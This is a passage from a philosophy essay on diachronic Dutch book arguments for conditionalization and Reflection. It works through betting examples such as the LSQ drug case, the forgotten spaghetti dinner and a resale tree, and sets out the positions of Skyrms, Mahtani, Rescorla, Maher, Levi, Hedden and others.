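The bets would be no argument for conditionalization if agents that conditionalize could also be guaranteed to lose. Hájek (2009), in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, illustrates this by noting that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule if its followers die too. Skyrms completed the argument in 1987 by proving that if an agent's credences obey the probability axioms and it updates by conditionalization, no set of bets offered before and after the report can guarantee it a loss.

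To sketch the proof, suppose the agent accepts some trades on Monday and others on Thursday, with Thursday's trades depending on the report. On each day, it accepts a trade only if the expected gain is at least zero by its credences that day. Since the agent conditionalizes, its Thursday credences are its Monday credences conditional on the report. Averaged over the possible reports, Thursday's trades therefore also have an expected gain of at least zero by Monday's credences. So the two days' trades together cannot lose money in every possible outcome, because their combined expected gain would then be negative.

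The step from Thursday to Monday fails for the agent that plans to move to 0.6. Selling the ticket for $0.60 is fair by its Thursday credences, but the same sale gives away $0.20 by its Monday credences conditional on a good report.

The theorem needs both of its conditions. An agent whose credences break the probability axioms can lose money on bets placed on Monday alone, even if it always conditionalizes. The possible reports must also form a partition, as Dimitri Gallow has stressed. Skyrms's version covers only bookmakers who bet on finitely many events after the report. Rescorla notes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that he has since removed this limit.

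### Why the bookmaker needs a rule fixed in advance

The bookmaker had to know on Monday what the agent's credence would be on Thursday after a good report, because the third ticket pays the difference between 0.8 and 0.6. If the agent has no plan, the bookmaker can only guess. Suppose he guesses 0.6 and sells the same three tickets, but the agent's credence after a good report is 0.9. The agent will then sell the first ticket for no less than $0.90. If the bookmaker pays that, the agent has received $1.10 after spending $0.90. If he refuses, the agent keeps the ticket and will be $0.30 ahead if the horse wins.

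Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the bets work only against an agent that has committed itself to a particular departure from conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the agent might not carry out its plan but has a definite probability of doing so, the bookmaker can in some cases still secure his profit with a side bet that he wins when the agent does something else. But the argument does not establish that an agent must have such a probability. It therefore supports the conclusion that an agent should not settle in advance on a rule that departs from conditionalization, which is narrower than the conclusion that an agent should always conditionalize.

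An agent that simply changes its mind is not thereby inconsistent. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, shows why with the example of a cricket match. In the morning someone thinks the match has an even chance of being cancelled. Dark clouds gather, and by lunchtime her credence in a cancellation is 3/4. A bookmaker who had known this in the morning could have paid her 50p for a promise of £1 if the match is cancelled, then sold the same promise back to her at lunchtime for 75p. She would be certain to lose 25p, although she had only responded to the clouds. If trades arranged with such foreknowledge counted, everyone who ever learned anything would be inconsistent. Mahtani therefore requires that the bookmaker be able to design a strategy in advance that he knows will succeed.

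Hájek disagrees about the unplanned case. He holds that an agent that fails to conditionalize is exposed whether or not it follows a rule, because a bookmaker could find the right bets by luck and they would still guarantee the loss. Whether this is correct depends on whether there is a fact on Monday about how the agent *would* change its beliefs after a good report, even if nobody knows it. If there is, the right tickets lose whether the report is good or bad, whereas the cricket fan loses only if the clouds appear. If there is no such fact, because the agent will make up its mind on the day, then some of the choices it could make would leave it with a profit, so the loss is not guaranteed.

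The planned case comes closest to inconsistency. On Monday the agent is willing to pay $0.80 for a ticket on the horse, refundable if the report is bad. It also plans to treat $0.60 as a fair price for the same ticket once the report is good. If its plans are part of its present state of mind, so are both prices. David Christensen has questioned whether even this case is inconsistent, arguing that an agent's earlier and later selves may disagree as harmlessly as a husband and wife.

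### The same bets against self-distrust

An agent can expect a bad change of belief without planning it. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), van Fraassen showed that the same bets work there too. His target is an agent that violates Reflection. In symbols, if P is the agent's credence now and P′ its credence at some later time, Reflection requires

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

for every r to which the agent gives some chance.

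Suppose the agent with the horse has no plan but suspects that it will turn timid. Let E now be the proposition that on Thursday its credence in a win will be exactly 0.6, instead of the good report. The agent gives E probability 0.5, and its current credence in a win given E is 0.8. The bookmaker sells the three tickets at the same prices as before. On Thursday he checks the agent's credence and, if it is 0.6, buys back the first ticket for $0.60. The agent loses $0.10 whether or not it has turned timid.

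No rule is needed this time, because E specifies the credence that the agent will have. The loss has the same form as before. It is the probability that the later credence will be r, multiplied by the gap between r and the agent's present credence in A given that the later credence will be r.

If both arguments are sound, an agent must defer to whatever it will later believe. That is reasonable if the agent expects to learn something and respond to it properly. The last section used Reflection in that setting. But the bets apply equally to an agent that expects to change its mind for some other reason.

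### Spaghetti and the flying drug

William Talbott's 1991 counterexample to Reflection concerns forgetting. A woman is 99 percent sure that she had spaghetti for dinner last night, 16 November. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the dinner, her credence that she ate spaghetti on that date will be 0.1. Reflection requires that if she supposes today that her later credence will be 0.1, her credence on that supposition must also be 0.1. But she learns from the supposition only that she will forget, which is no evidence about what she ate.

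Supposing that she is certain to forget, the bookmaker hardly needs the insurance ticket. He sells her a $1 ticket on last night's spaghetti for $0.99 and buys it back next November for $0.10. She resells at a loss whatever she learns in the meantime, so she fails the test of the last section outright. The proof behind that test began with the assumption that today's value is the average of the later ones, and forgetting breaks that assumption. (She would also have to lose the receipt. A woman who finds that she once paid 99 cents for this ticket has been reminded of her dinner.)

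Forgetting is an awkward counterexample for anyone who wants to keep conditionalization, because it violates conditionalization too. In Mahtani's version, adapted from Talbott, someone is certain that he is eating meatballs. A year later, his credence that he was eating them then is 0.1, although he has learned nothing relevant in between. Under conditionalization, he should still be certain. Mahtani considers an amended rule that applies only when the agent has lost no evidence.

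Christensen's example, also from 1991, involves no loss of evidence. A man has just swallowed a drug called LSQ. He expects it to make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly, without giving him the power to do so or impairing his other faculties. Reflection requires him to be confident now that he can fly, supposing that he will later believe it. He obviously should not be, because what he believes on the drug has no bearing on whether he can fly.

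Suppose the man thinks the dose has an even chance of working and will raise his credence in flying to 0.61 if it does. His current credence in flying is 0.01, both on the assumption that the dose works and on the assumption that it doesn't. His later credence would be too high instead of too low, so a bookmaker could have him sell the first two tickets and buy the last one. He would still buy the insurance.

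| Trade | If the drug works | If the drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man sells, for $0.50, a ticket paying $100 if the drug works and he can fly | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Man sells, for $0.50, a ticket paying $1 if the drug fails | +$0.50 | +$0.50 − $1 |
| Man buys, for $30, a ticket paying $60 if the drug works | −$30 + $60 | −$30 |
| An hour later, man buys a ticket paying $100 if he can fly | −$61 | no trade |
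| Total | −$30 | −$30 |

If the drug works and he *can* fly, he pays $100 on the first ticket and collects $100 on the last, so the total does not change. Each trade is fair by the credences he has when he makes it. He loses 0.5 × 0.60 × $100 = $30, which matches the formula.

Most philosophers think that the man's present credences are sensible, and many of them also want to keep the argument for conditionalization. Those who do must find a difference between the two sets of bets, and the drug case is a good test of any proposed difference. Van Fraassen (1995) kept Reflection. He observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresees that the sirens will disturb his judgment, and he answered them with a generalised principle and an argument that no longer relied on Dutch books.

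### Incoherence or self-doubt

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) first limits Reflection to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, a principle called Qualified Reflection. The man on LSQ is not certain of this, so the principle does not apply to him. Briggs adds that an agent who is nearly certain to conditionalize should come close to obeying Reflection.

Someone can be nearly certain that he will conditionalize and still violate Reflection badly. Suppose a man thinks there is only one chance in a hundred that someone has slipped LSQ into his coffee, and so is nearly certain that he will conditionalize. If he supposes that in an hour he will be fairly confident that he can fly, the drug is by far the most likely explanation, so his credence that he can fly, given that supposition, should stay close to zero. He then violates Reflection as badly as the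 man who swallowed the drug on purpose. The bookmaker's profit is smaller, however, because the formula multiplies the gap between the two credences by the small probability that it will arise.

Briggs counts an agent as open to a Dutch book if its credences endorse a set of bets that loses in every possible world where it has those credences. The book shows *incoherence* only if the set would also lose in worlds where the agent believes something else. Otherwise it shows only *self-doubt*, the agent's suspicion that it will not reason well.

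The drug case has the result Briggs intends. If the drug fails, the man ends up with the first three bets in the table and loses $30. The same three bets would have made him $31 if the drug had worked and he still could not fly. If the drug works, he has all four bets, which would have made him $9 if it had failed and he could fly. Both sets lose because of how they fit with what he comes to believe, not because they are bad in themselves.

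The Lewis–Teller bets do not lose money in every world either. After a good report, the agent has bought three tickets for $0.90 and sold the first back for $0.60. In a world where the report was actually bad, the second ticket would pay $0.80, leaving the agent $0.50 ahead. To keep the argument for conditionalization, Briggs counts only worlds where whatever the agent learns is true, which rules out the world with the bad report.

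It can also rule out the worlds that saved the man on LSQ from a certain loss. Suppose that after an hour he notices what he believes, so that "my credence in flying is 0.61" is now part of his evidence. Then the only worlds that count are those where the drug worked, and in all of them his four bets lose $30. If he also notices when the drug has failed, the three bets lose $30 in every world that counts. So whether the test classes him as incoherent or merely self-doubting depends on whether he notices what he believes. In *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), Mahtani objects more generally that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt, and Rescorla agrees.

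### Reinterpreting the bets

Mahtani's own proposal is that the problem has nothing to do with time. She imagines Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75 but who is only 80 percent sure that this is her credence. Charlotte will therefore sell for £0.80 a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75. Her credences guarantee both that she will accept this bet and that she will lose 20p on it, yet it is hardly incoherent to be unsure of one's exact credence.

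Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent if they cannot all be true under any interpretation of their non-logical words. "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. "All pencils are fish" and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" conflict whatever the words mean. Mahtani applies the same standard to bets, so an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under *every* interpretation of the claims they are about. Someone with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation is incoherent, because exactly one of the two is true whatever the claim means. Charlotte is not incoherent by this standard, because her bets might not lose if "credence" meant something else.

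So does the man on LSQ. The bookmaker offers the last ticket when the man's credence is in fact 0.61, but the earlier tickets depend on whether the sentence "his credence will be 0.61" is true. If "credence" referred to half the quantity it actually refers to, the sentence would be false when the drug worked. The first ticket would then lapse while the last one was still in force, and if "he can fly" were true under the same interpretation, he would make $9, as in Briggs's alternative world. In Mahtani's own, milder example, a woman called Delia suspects that by ten in the evening she will be drunk and irrationally convinced that kebabs are healthy.

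The Lewis–Teller bets guarantee the agent a loss under every interpretation, because they depend on the same sentence E that the agent either learns or does not. They also require the bookmaker to know in advance what credence the agent would have after learning E. Mahtani leaves open whether the bookmaker is entitled to that information, and so whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

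If the observant man learns that his credence is 0.61, he fails to conditionalize on what he has learned, since conditionalizing would have left his credence in flying at 0.01. A bookmaker who knew in advance how he would respond could therefore use the argument for conditionalization against him. The amended rule's exception for people who forget does not apply to him, because he has forgotten nothing. Mahtani's test implies that his violation of Reflection is not incoherent, but his failure to conditionalize may still be.

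Joel Pust argued in 2021 that Mahtani's notion of logical form is too narrow, and that on a more plausible one, cases of self-doubt and violations of Reflection both count as incoherent. If he is right, varying the meaning of "credence" can't clear the man on LSQ of incoherence. Rescorla objects to varying meanings at all, on the grounds that people bet on propositions, and a wager on what the sentence might have meant is a different wager. On this view, the fact that "fly" could have meant "walk" is irrelevant to the bet the man made when he paid $61 for the flying ticket.

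### What the bookmaker has to know

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock suggested that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookmaker can make it without knowing anything the agent doesn't. This condition works fairly well for the spaghetti dinner, since next November the bookmaker may have to rely on a memory that the woman has lost. Hitchcock acknowledged that it does not help with LSQ. The drug doesn't affect the man's memory, and the bookmaker can carry out the whole scheme knowing only what the man knows.

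Rescorla raises a different objection, that van Fraassen's bookmaker may not know the agent's later credence. The bookmaker has to offer the last bet if and only if that credence is exactly r, but people misjudge other people's credences, and their own. Suppose the drug works and the bookmaker fails to notice. He offers nothing, and the man, who has the first three bets and cannot fly, is $31 ahead. Since this could happen, Rescorla says, the loss was never guaranteed.

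Catonini and Lanzani reject the related complaint that a bookmaker would have to know the agent's beliefs. They argue that he could find the bets by trial and error, or that an investor might pick them for himself. This answers people who doubt that anyone would ever offer the bets, but it does not address Rescorla's point that in some outcomes the bookmaker makes a mistake and the agent wins.

Rescorla shows how to answer the objection that the argument for conditionalization also assumes too much, since it supposes that the agent and the bookmaker both learn the true report. With the original bets, if they both misread a bad report as good, the agent sells back a worthless ticket for $0.60 and ends up $0.50 ahead. The bookmaker can prevent this by making the final sale conditional too, so that both sides undo it if the report turns out to have been bad. The agent then loses its $0.10 even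 if both have misread the report.

No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla extends Skyrms's converse theorem to cases where the agent becomes certain of something false, and shows that an agent that conditionalizes is safe from certain loss even if it violates Reflection.

If the man learns that his credence in flying is 0.61 and conditionalizes, his credence becomes 0.01, so what he learned is false. Rescorla accepts this consequence. The man is still right about flying, although he is mistaken about his own credence. When the bookmaker, who makes the same mistake, offers him the flying ticket for $61, he turns it down because it is worth only $1 to him.

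The theorem does not protect Christensen's man, however, because he does not conditionalize. When LSQ works, his credence in flying really does go up to 0.61. A bookmaker who knows what the drug does could let E be a positive blood test and use the repaired Lewis–Teller bets, without having to observe the man's credence. Rescorla's result therefore shows that the man's distrust of his later self does not by itself expose him to a certain loss. The jump in his credence, which he is right to distrust, exposes him to it.

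Rescorla also grants, for the sake of argument, that the bets might work against an agent that thinks it can't possibly be mistaken about its own later credences. He thinks this concession is harmless because no human is like that. But we could stipulate that Christensen's man has perfect insight into his own beliefs and is sure that he does, and it would seem no less sensible for him to expect the drug to mislead him.

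### Which credence is at fault

Richard Pettigrew blames the jump. He pointed out in 2020 that Reflection constrains what an agent believes at a single time, whereas the bets exploit its credences at two times. With the exception of Rescorla's mistaken man, an agent that violates Reflection cannot go on to conditionalize, so any updating rule it has is a bad one. On this view the bets reveal a fault in the rule, not in today's credences, so for the man on LSQ the fault lies entirely in the 0.61 rather than the 0.01.

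The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that agents who violate Reflection face a certain loss whatever credences they come to have, and whether or not they have adopted a rule. The drug case supports this objection. If the dose is a dud, the man's credence stays at 0.01 and he still loses $30, so we can't blame the loss on a bad change of belief. Pettigrew could answer that what matters is how the man would have responded if the dose had worked. But that disposition comes from the pill, so it is odd to call it a rule that he has adopted.

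A later theorem of Pettigrew's, from 2023, does not involve beliefs about one's own beliefs. For a single change of belief, it establishes the averaging test that Catonini and Lanzani later extended to longer courses of learning. They add that part of the theorem fails when a discovery rules out some of the possibilities. Suppose that LSQ is certain to work and will leave the man's credence in flying somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Today's credence of 0.01 cannot be an average of numbers in that range, so bets on flying alone are enough to guarantee him a loss. If the dose might be a dud and leave him at 0.01, today's credence is within the range of possible later credences, and the bookmaker must also trade on whether the drug works, as he does in the table. The theorem shows when the man is exposed to certain loss, but not whether he has done anything wrong.

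In 2013, Simon Huttegger accepted the conclusion that the others tried to avoid, that the bets establish Reflection as a genuine requirement of consistency. But he considered it an ideal requirement, and held that in bad circumstances the most rational thing to do may be to fall short of it. On this account, the man on LSQ has a defect, because his present and expected credences cannot jointly guide his trades without losing him money, but he is right to have it. The *Encyclopedia* is sympathetic to part of this, holding that any credences that lead to a certain loss are to some extent defective as a guide to action. It also notes that philosophers still dispute whether violating Reflection is a form of *inconsistency* at all.

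Huttegger's view has the advantage of not needing a line between good and bad Dutch books, which Briggs and Mahtani both had trouble drawing. It also explains why the bets seem to reveal something even though the man seems blameless. But it makes "ideal" an odd word for what the man lacks. Because he has already swallowed the pill, he could satisfy Reflection now only by believing that he may well be able to fly if the drug works, or that it has no chance of working. Either way, he would be ignoring good evidence to avoid losing $30 to a bookmaker.

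## Whether the mistake lies in buying, in selling or in neither choice alone

A third horse runs the following week, this time with no laboratory. On Monday the agent's credence in a win is 0.5, so a ticket that pays $100 if the horse wins is worth $50 to it. The agent knows that it loses confidence as a race approaches. By Thursday its credence will be 0.25, whatever it has learned about the horse, and the ticket will be worth $25. The bookmaker is selling the ticket for $40 on Monday, and the dealer will offer $30 for it on Thursday.

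An agent that makes both trades loses $10 for certain. Its later prices do not average to its earlier one, so it fails the test for a justified resale. But the test applies to the agent's whole plan and does not identify either trade as the mistake. On Monday the agent pays $40 for something it values at $50, and on Thursday it gets $30 for something it values at $25.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

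Decision theorists solve a tree like this one by backward induction, starting with the last choice. On Thursday, an agent that owns the ticket sells it, because the $30 offer is more than the $25 the ticket is then worth to the agent. Buying on Monday therefore leads to a $10 loss, which the agent should compare with the $0 it gets by declining. The two valuations rank the possible courses of action differently.

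| Course | By Monday's valuation | By Thursday's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and keep | $50 − $40 = +$10 | $25 − $40 = −$15 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |
| Buy and sell | −$10 | −$10 |

A naive agent doesn't consider what it will choose on Thursday. It pays $40 for a ticket it thinks is worth $50, meaning to keep it, and sells it three days later. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would sell the ticket, so it doesn't buy it. A resolute agent buys the ticket and keeps it because that was the plan, even though by Thursday it thinks the ticket is worth $25 and could sell it for $30.

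The sophisticated agent's reasoning implies that the naive agent's mistake was buying the ticket on Monday. The ticket was worth $50 only to someone who would keep it, and this agent was never going to collect more than $30. Once it owned the ticket and no longer wanted to take the risk, selling was the best option by its own preferences.

The sophisticated agent's nerves still leave it worse off, because it passes up the $10 that buying and keeping the ticket is worth on Monday. It would pay up to $50 for a ticket that it could not resell, but only up to $30 for this one. The right to resell added $5 to the ticket's value for the agent with the second horse, but it takes away $20 for this agent, which expects to use the right badly.

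### Seeing the loss coming

The agents in the last section also knew what they might later believe, so they could have declined the first bets. Isaac Levi raised this objection to diachronic Dutch books in 1987, and Maher worked it out as a decision tree in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992).

In Maher's example, someone is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. She gives herself an even chance of having ten drinks tonight. A bookmaker offers her a bet in which she wins 2 units of utility if she gets drunk and cannot drive safely, loses 2 if she gets drunk and can, and loses 1 if she stays sober. By her present credences, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If she gets drunk, he will offer her a second bet, in which she wins 1 if she can drive safely and loses 3 if she cannot, and she will accept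 it. She therefore loses 1 overall whether she stays sober or gets drunk, and whether or not she can then drive safely.

But she can work this out while sober. Taking the first bet leads to a certain loss of 1 and refusing it leads to 0, so she refuses. She violates Reflection, yet she is not willing to accept a sure loss. Maher thinks Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason.

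The agent can value a ticket's payout at $50 and still refuse to buy the ticket for $40, because she takes the resale into account. Her refusal need not contradict her credences, even though credences are supposed to show in the bets an agent accepts. Maher compares her to a gambler who gives rain a probability of 1/2 but turns down an even bet on it because he will owe tax on his winnings and cannot deduct his losses. He still gives rain the same probability, but the tax makes the bet worse than even.

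Making the agent unsure whether the dealer will turn up does not rescue the Dutch book, because the loss is then no longer certain. If the agent assigns probability x to the dealer turning up, buying the ticket is worth −$10x + $10(1 − x). This is positive whenever x is below one half, so the agent buys and may well lose $10, but it is not irrational to risk a loss for the sake of a gain. Buying is not irrational merely because the dealer could inflict the loss whenever he liked, just as it is not irrational for Maher to go for a walk merely because his neighbour could shoot him whenever he walks past the house.

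Another possible repair is to insist that a rational agent never expects to make choices it now considers bad. Maher rejects this because someone may expect to take a mind-altering drug against her will. He adds that the claim restates Reflection, so assuming it in an argument for Reflection would be circular.

### Skyrms's reply

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, denies that the original theorem contains any formal mistake. The theorem describes an agent that posts its fair prices and honours them, and that cannot back out when it sees what a customer is planning. Skyrms also answers the objection on its own terms. In Maher's tree, the bookmaker stops offering bets if the agent refuses his first offer, but nothing in the Lewis–Teller scheme requires him to stop.

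The cautious agent from the last section has a credence of 0.8 in a win given a good report, but plans to move only to 0.6 if it gets one. If it makes all the trades, it loses $0.10. Suppose it refuses Monday's three tickets. After a good report, the bookmaker still offers it $0.60 for a promise to pay him $1 if the horse wins. The agent now thinks this is a fair price and accepts.

The agent can foresee all of this on Monday. By its credences that day, the promise will cost an average of $0.80 if the report is good, so it expects to lose $0.20. Since a good report has a probability of 0.5, refusing is also worth −$0.10. If the bookmaker adds a cent to the agent's side of every trade, accepting becomes the better choice because it brings in three more cents, and the agent takes the tickets knowing that it will lose.

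If the agent had refused Monday's tickets, it would have gained $0.60, lost $0.40 or broken even by the end of the week. The tickets only replace that gamble with a sure loss equal to its average loss. Maher's drinker, however, does worse on average by refusing the first bet if the bookmaker will offer her the second anyway. She would then have an even chance of losing 3, an average loss of 1.5, so she should take the first bet and lose 1.

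Levi asked whether the bookmaker would come back. If returning were against the bookmaker's interest, the agent could dismiss his return as an empty threat. Skyrms answers by supposing that the bookmaker starts with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes. After a good report, the bookmaker values the promise at $0.80 and can buy it for $0.60, so returning is in his interest, whatever happened on Monday.

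Skyrms uses these two points to define a stricter notion of coherence. A Dutch book counts against the agent only if the bookmaker reveals his whole strategy in advance, the agent may work backwards through the tree before it bets, and every step of the bookmaker's strategy is in his own interest when he takes it. Skyrms shows that an agent with any updating rule except conditionalization is still open to a Dutch book. He agrees with Levi and Maher that this result does not oblige anyone to have an updating rule, and that an agent should not pursue coherence regardless of the consequences.

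### The resale tree with one feature changed

The same change has a larger effect on the single ticket. Suppose the dealer will pay $30 on Thursday to anyone who promises to pay him $100 if the horse wins. An agent with a ticket can keep this promise by handing the ticket over. An agent without one would have to pay the $100 out of its own money, but by Thursday it expects the promise to cost $25 on average, so it takes the $30 with or without a ticket.

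| Monday | Thursday | By Monday's valuation | By Thursday's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | sell | $30 − $40 = −$10 | $30 − $40 = −$10 |
| buy | do not sell | $50 − $40 = +$10 | $25 − $40 = −$15 |
| refuse | sell | $30 − $50 = −$20 | $30 − $25 = +$5 |
| refuse | do not sell | $0 | $0 |

The sophisticated agent knows that it will sell on Thursday, so it compares −$10 for buying with −$20 for refusing, and buys. It loses $10 for certain, just as the naive agent does. The purchase isn't foolish, even though the agent knew it would sell at a loss, because if it had refused, it would still have sold the same promise, with no ticket to cover it.

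The agent does not have to predict what it will do on Thursday, as Rabinowicz notes about the persistent bookmaker in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. It need only be sure that what it does now will affect neither the later offer nor its own response. Buying is $10 better by Monday's valuation whether or not the agent later sells.

So a sale the agent can foresee counts against the purchase only if refusing to buy would prevent the sale. The agent may be unsure whether it would. Let y be the probability that the dealer would also trade with an agent that has no ticket. Refusing is then worth −$20y, and the agent should buy if y is above one half.

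Money pumps, which are schemes to exploit agents with circular preferences, depend on the same condition. Suppose an agent prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. It starts with x and is offered up to three swaps, each to the next thing it prefers and each for a small fee. Rabinowicz shows that if a refusal ends the trading, a sophisticated agent swaps x for y and stops, because it foresees that if it took z, it would then swap back to x and be three fees poorer than when it started. If the exploiter repeats an offer that the agent has refused, backward induction leads the agent to make all three swaps, so it pays three fees and ends up with x again.

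### Whether the agent had anything better to do

Levi kept his position in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), which argues that neither money pumps nor diachronic Dutch books prove what people use them to prove. Rabinowicz quotes the main steps of the argument. Levi does accept ordinary Dutch book arguments, in which all the offers come at once. The agent in the first section paid $50 and $60 for tickets on both sides of a race, when it could have refused both and been certain to end up $10 better off.

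In the changed resale tree, the agent never does this. On Monday, buying leads to a loss of $10, while refusing leads to a loss of $70 if the horse wins and a gain of $30 if the horse loses, so neither option is better in every case. Doing nothing all week would guarantee $0, but that takes a choice on Monday and another on Thursday, and on Monday the agent can only predict the later one. The agent may still be paying for its combination of credences, but Levi calls this a kind of tax and sees nothing irrational in being liable to one.

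Rabinowicz grants that no single option was better, and replies by changing the example again. In the new version, the agent could settle the whole week on Monday but never thinks of doing so, and takes each offer as it comes. It could now choose to do nothing, just as the agent that bet on both sides of a race could have refused both tickets. Both agents lose because they judge their bets one at a time. Rabinowicz concludes that the two kinds of Dutch book have equal standing.

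He treats the two kinds as equal partly by claiming less for each. On his view, both show which credences an agent needs if it wants to be able to make its decisions separately without losing money, but neither shows that an agent's credences are irrational in themselves. He thinks bets spread over time give the stronger practical reason, because settling a week's choices together is usually harder than considering two tickets offered at once. He agrees with Levi that avoiding the tax does not justify every sacrifice, and he counts Reflection among the principles that an agent may have good reason to violate.

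The reply works only for an agent that controls what it does on Thursday. If such an agent loses $10 by not using that control, we could blame its way of making decisions as easily as its credences. If the agent lacks that control, Levi's point stands.

### Two bettors with one bank account

All these arguments depend on the assumption that an agent's credences on Monday and Thursday ought to be consistent unless it has learned something. Christensen questioned this in 1991 by dividing the bets between two people instead of two days. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, calls the result a Double Agent Dutch Book.

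Suppose a husband values the $100 ticket at $50 and his wife, who is more pessimistic, values it at $25. A dealer sells the husband a ticket for $40 and buys it from the wife for $30, so their shared bank account is $10 down before the race. Each spouse may have weighed the evidence reasonably from a different starting point, so the loss does not show that either is irrational. Christensen saw no relevant difference between this case and one in which a single person holds the two opinions at different times.

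The couple can also reproduce the changed tree. If the husband knows that his wife is about to take $30 from the dealer and promise to pay $100 if the horse wins, then by his own credences he should buy the $40 ticket to cover the promise. He is right to do this even though it locks in a $10 loss for the account.

The conclusion is a problem for Christensen, as Miller points out, because he accepts conditionalization, and the main argument for it relies on bets spread over time. Christensen also came to treat disagreement between equally well-informed people as a reason for concern, which weakens the comparison with a harmless quarrel. A wife who discovers that her equally well-informed husband thinks the ticket is worth twice as much has some reason to reconsider her own figure, and so does an agent that remembers what it thought on Monday.

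Miller goes further and gives the same status to inconsistencies among bets made at one time, among bets spread over time and between people. He borrows from computer science the idea of a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty part of a system sends different values to different observers. Miller argues that all three kinds of inconsistency arise only when such a fault goes uncorrected, and that an agent with uncorrected faults is equally exposed to all three. If so, there is no principled reason to require an ideally rational agent to avoid only the simultaneous kind. He does not offer this ideal as a standard for human beings.

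His account fits two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, because at least one of them has made a mistake. It is less convincing for the husband and wife, because there may be no mistake to find if Christensen is right that two people can reasonably start from different credences.

### Hedden: rationality applies only at a time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden turns Christensen's comparison into a general theory. A time-slice is a person at one moment, and Hedden holds that, for purposes of rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in the same way as two different people. One part of the view, Synchronicity, is that what an agent ought to believe now does not depend directly on what it believed before. The other, Impartiality, is that an agent should treat its beliefs about its own past and future opinions as it treats its beliefs about other people's.

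Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks that what the woman in Los Angeles ought to believe depends only on her evidence, so we can say what it is without settling that dispute. Conditionalization ties her credences to her *own* earlier ones, so under that rule the answer depends on whether she is the same person as the woman in New York.

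Hedden describes a diachronic Dutch book as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The four-row table above has this form. By Monday's valuation, the agent does $10 better by buying, whether or not it sells on Thursday, and by Thursday's, it does $5 better by selling, whether or not it bought. Yet by both valuations, buying and then selling loses $10, while doing neither comes to $0. Most people do not call either prisoner irrational for betraying the other, and Hedden thinks the Monday and Thursday selves should not be called irrational either.

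Unlike prisoners, who need not care about each other, people usually care about their later selves. Hedden replies that the dilemma remains, because the two selves have the same interests and disagree only about which bets will serve them. A critic could also say that the agent ought not to make *both* trades, even if it ought to make each of them. Hedden answers, much as Levi does, that an agent cannot choose a series of acts at a single moment, since later selves must cooperate to carry it out.

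The agent has less excuse in the resale tree without the change, because refusing to buy on Monday prevents the sale. Monday's self can therefore secure $0 on its own, and an agent that buys with full foresight makes a mistake by its own Monday credences. Hedden's defence covers only cases where the later self will sell whatever the earlier self does.

Hedden's view still finds fault with the agent. He holds that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, a thesis he calls Uniqueness. On Thursday the agent has no evidence about the horse that could account for a fall from 0.5 to 0.25. At least one of those credences must therefore be wrong, because it doesn't fit the evidence the agent had at that time, not because it clashes with the other. But the woman who forgot her spaghetti dinner has lost evidence, so on Hedden's view she may be right to be nearly certain in November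 and doubtful a year later.

This is an attractive way to separate the two cases, but it depends heavily on Uniqueness. Many philosophers think jurors can reasonably disagree after hearing the same evidence. If so, 0.5 and 0.25 might both be reasonable, and Hedden would need another way to criticise a man who switches between them every few hours. He mentions one, a rule that an agent should never be *disposed* to abandon its present credences for others. That rule counts against an agent that plans to depart from conditionalization but not against one that simply changes its mind, which is almost the same distinction van Fraassen had drawn.

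Other critics deny that norms about single moments can cover all of rationality. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that there are norms for reasoning and that they govern how attitudes should change. *A Reply to the Synchronist* makes a related case for norms that govern processes. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) adds a norm that an agent with a partial plan should fill in the details. Someone who agrees with Hedden could treat such norms as useful habits that keep an agent's beliefs in line with its evidence at each moment. Breaking one would then be no extra failing if the agent still ended up with the right beliefs.

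DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* takes Hedden's view as a reason to doubt that rationality requires dynamic consistency at all. If an agent's later selves are like other people, the agent has no more duty to finish its old plans than to finish a stranger's.

### The case for resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen took the opposite view and defended agents that stick to their plans. He argued, largely on practical grounds, that an agent that can carry out a plan because it adopted that plan does better than one that can only predict its own later choices. Unlike Strotz's planner, it does not have to use resources on precommitment.

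In the original resale tree, the resolute agent buys the ticket, keeps it and is $10 ahead by Monday's valuation, while the sophisticated agent gains nothing. But on Thursday the resolute agent thinks it is $15 behind and wishes it had declined to buy. Only someone who already trusts Monday's valuation will therefore see the resolute agent's plan as a success.

The changed tree makes a better case for it. Doing nothing all week is the only course that ranks above buying and selling on both valuations. An agent that can decide on Monday to refuse both offers, and then does refuse them, saves $10 on either valuation. This is the agent Rabinowicz imagined, which could decide on the whole week at once, except that here it uses that ability. The sophisticated agent sees the same table but cannot carry out this plan.

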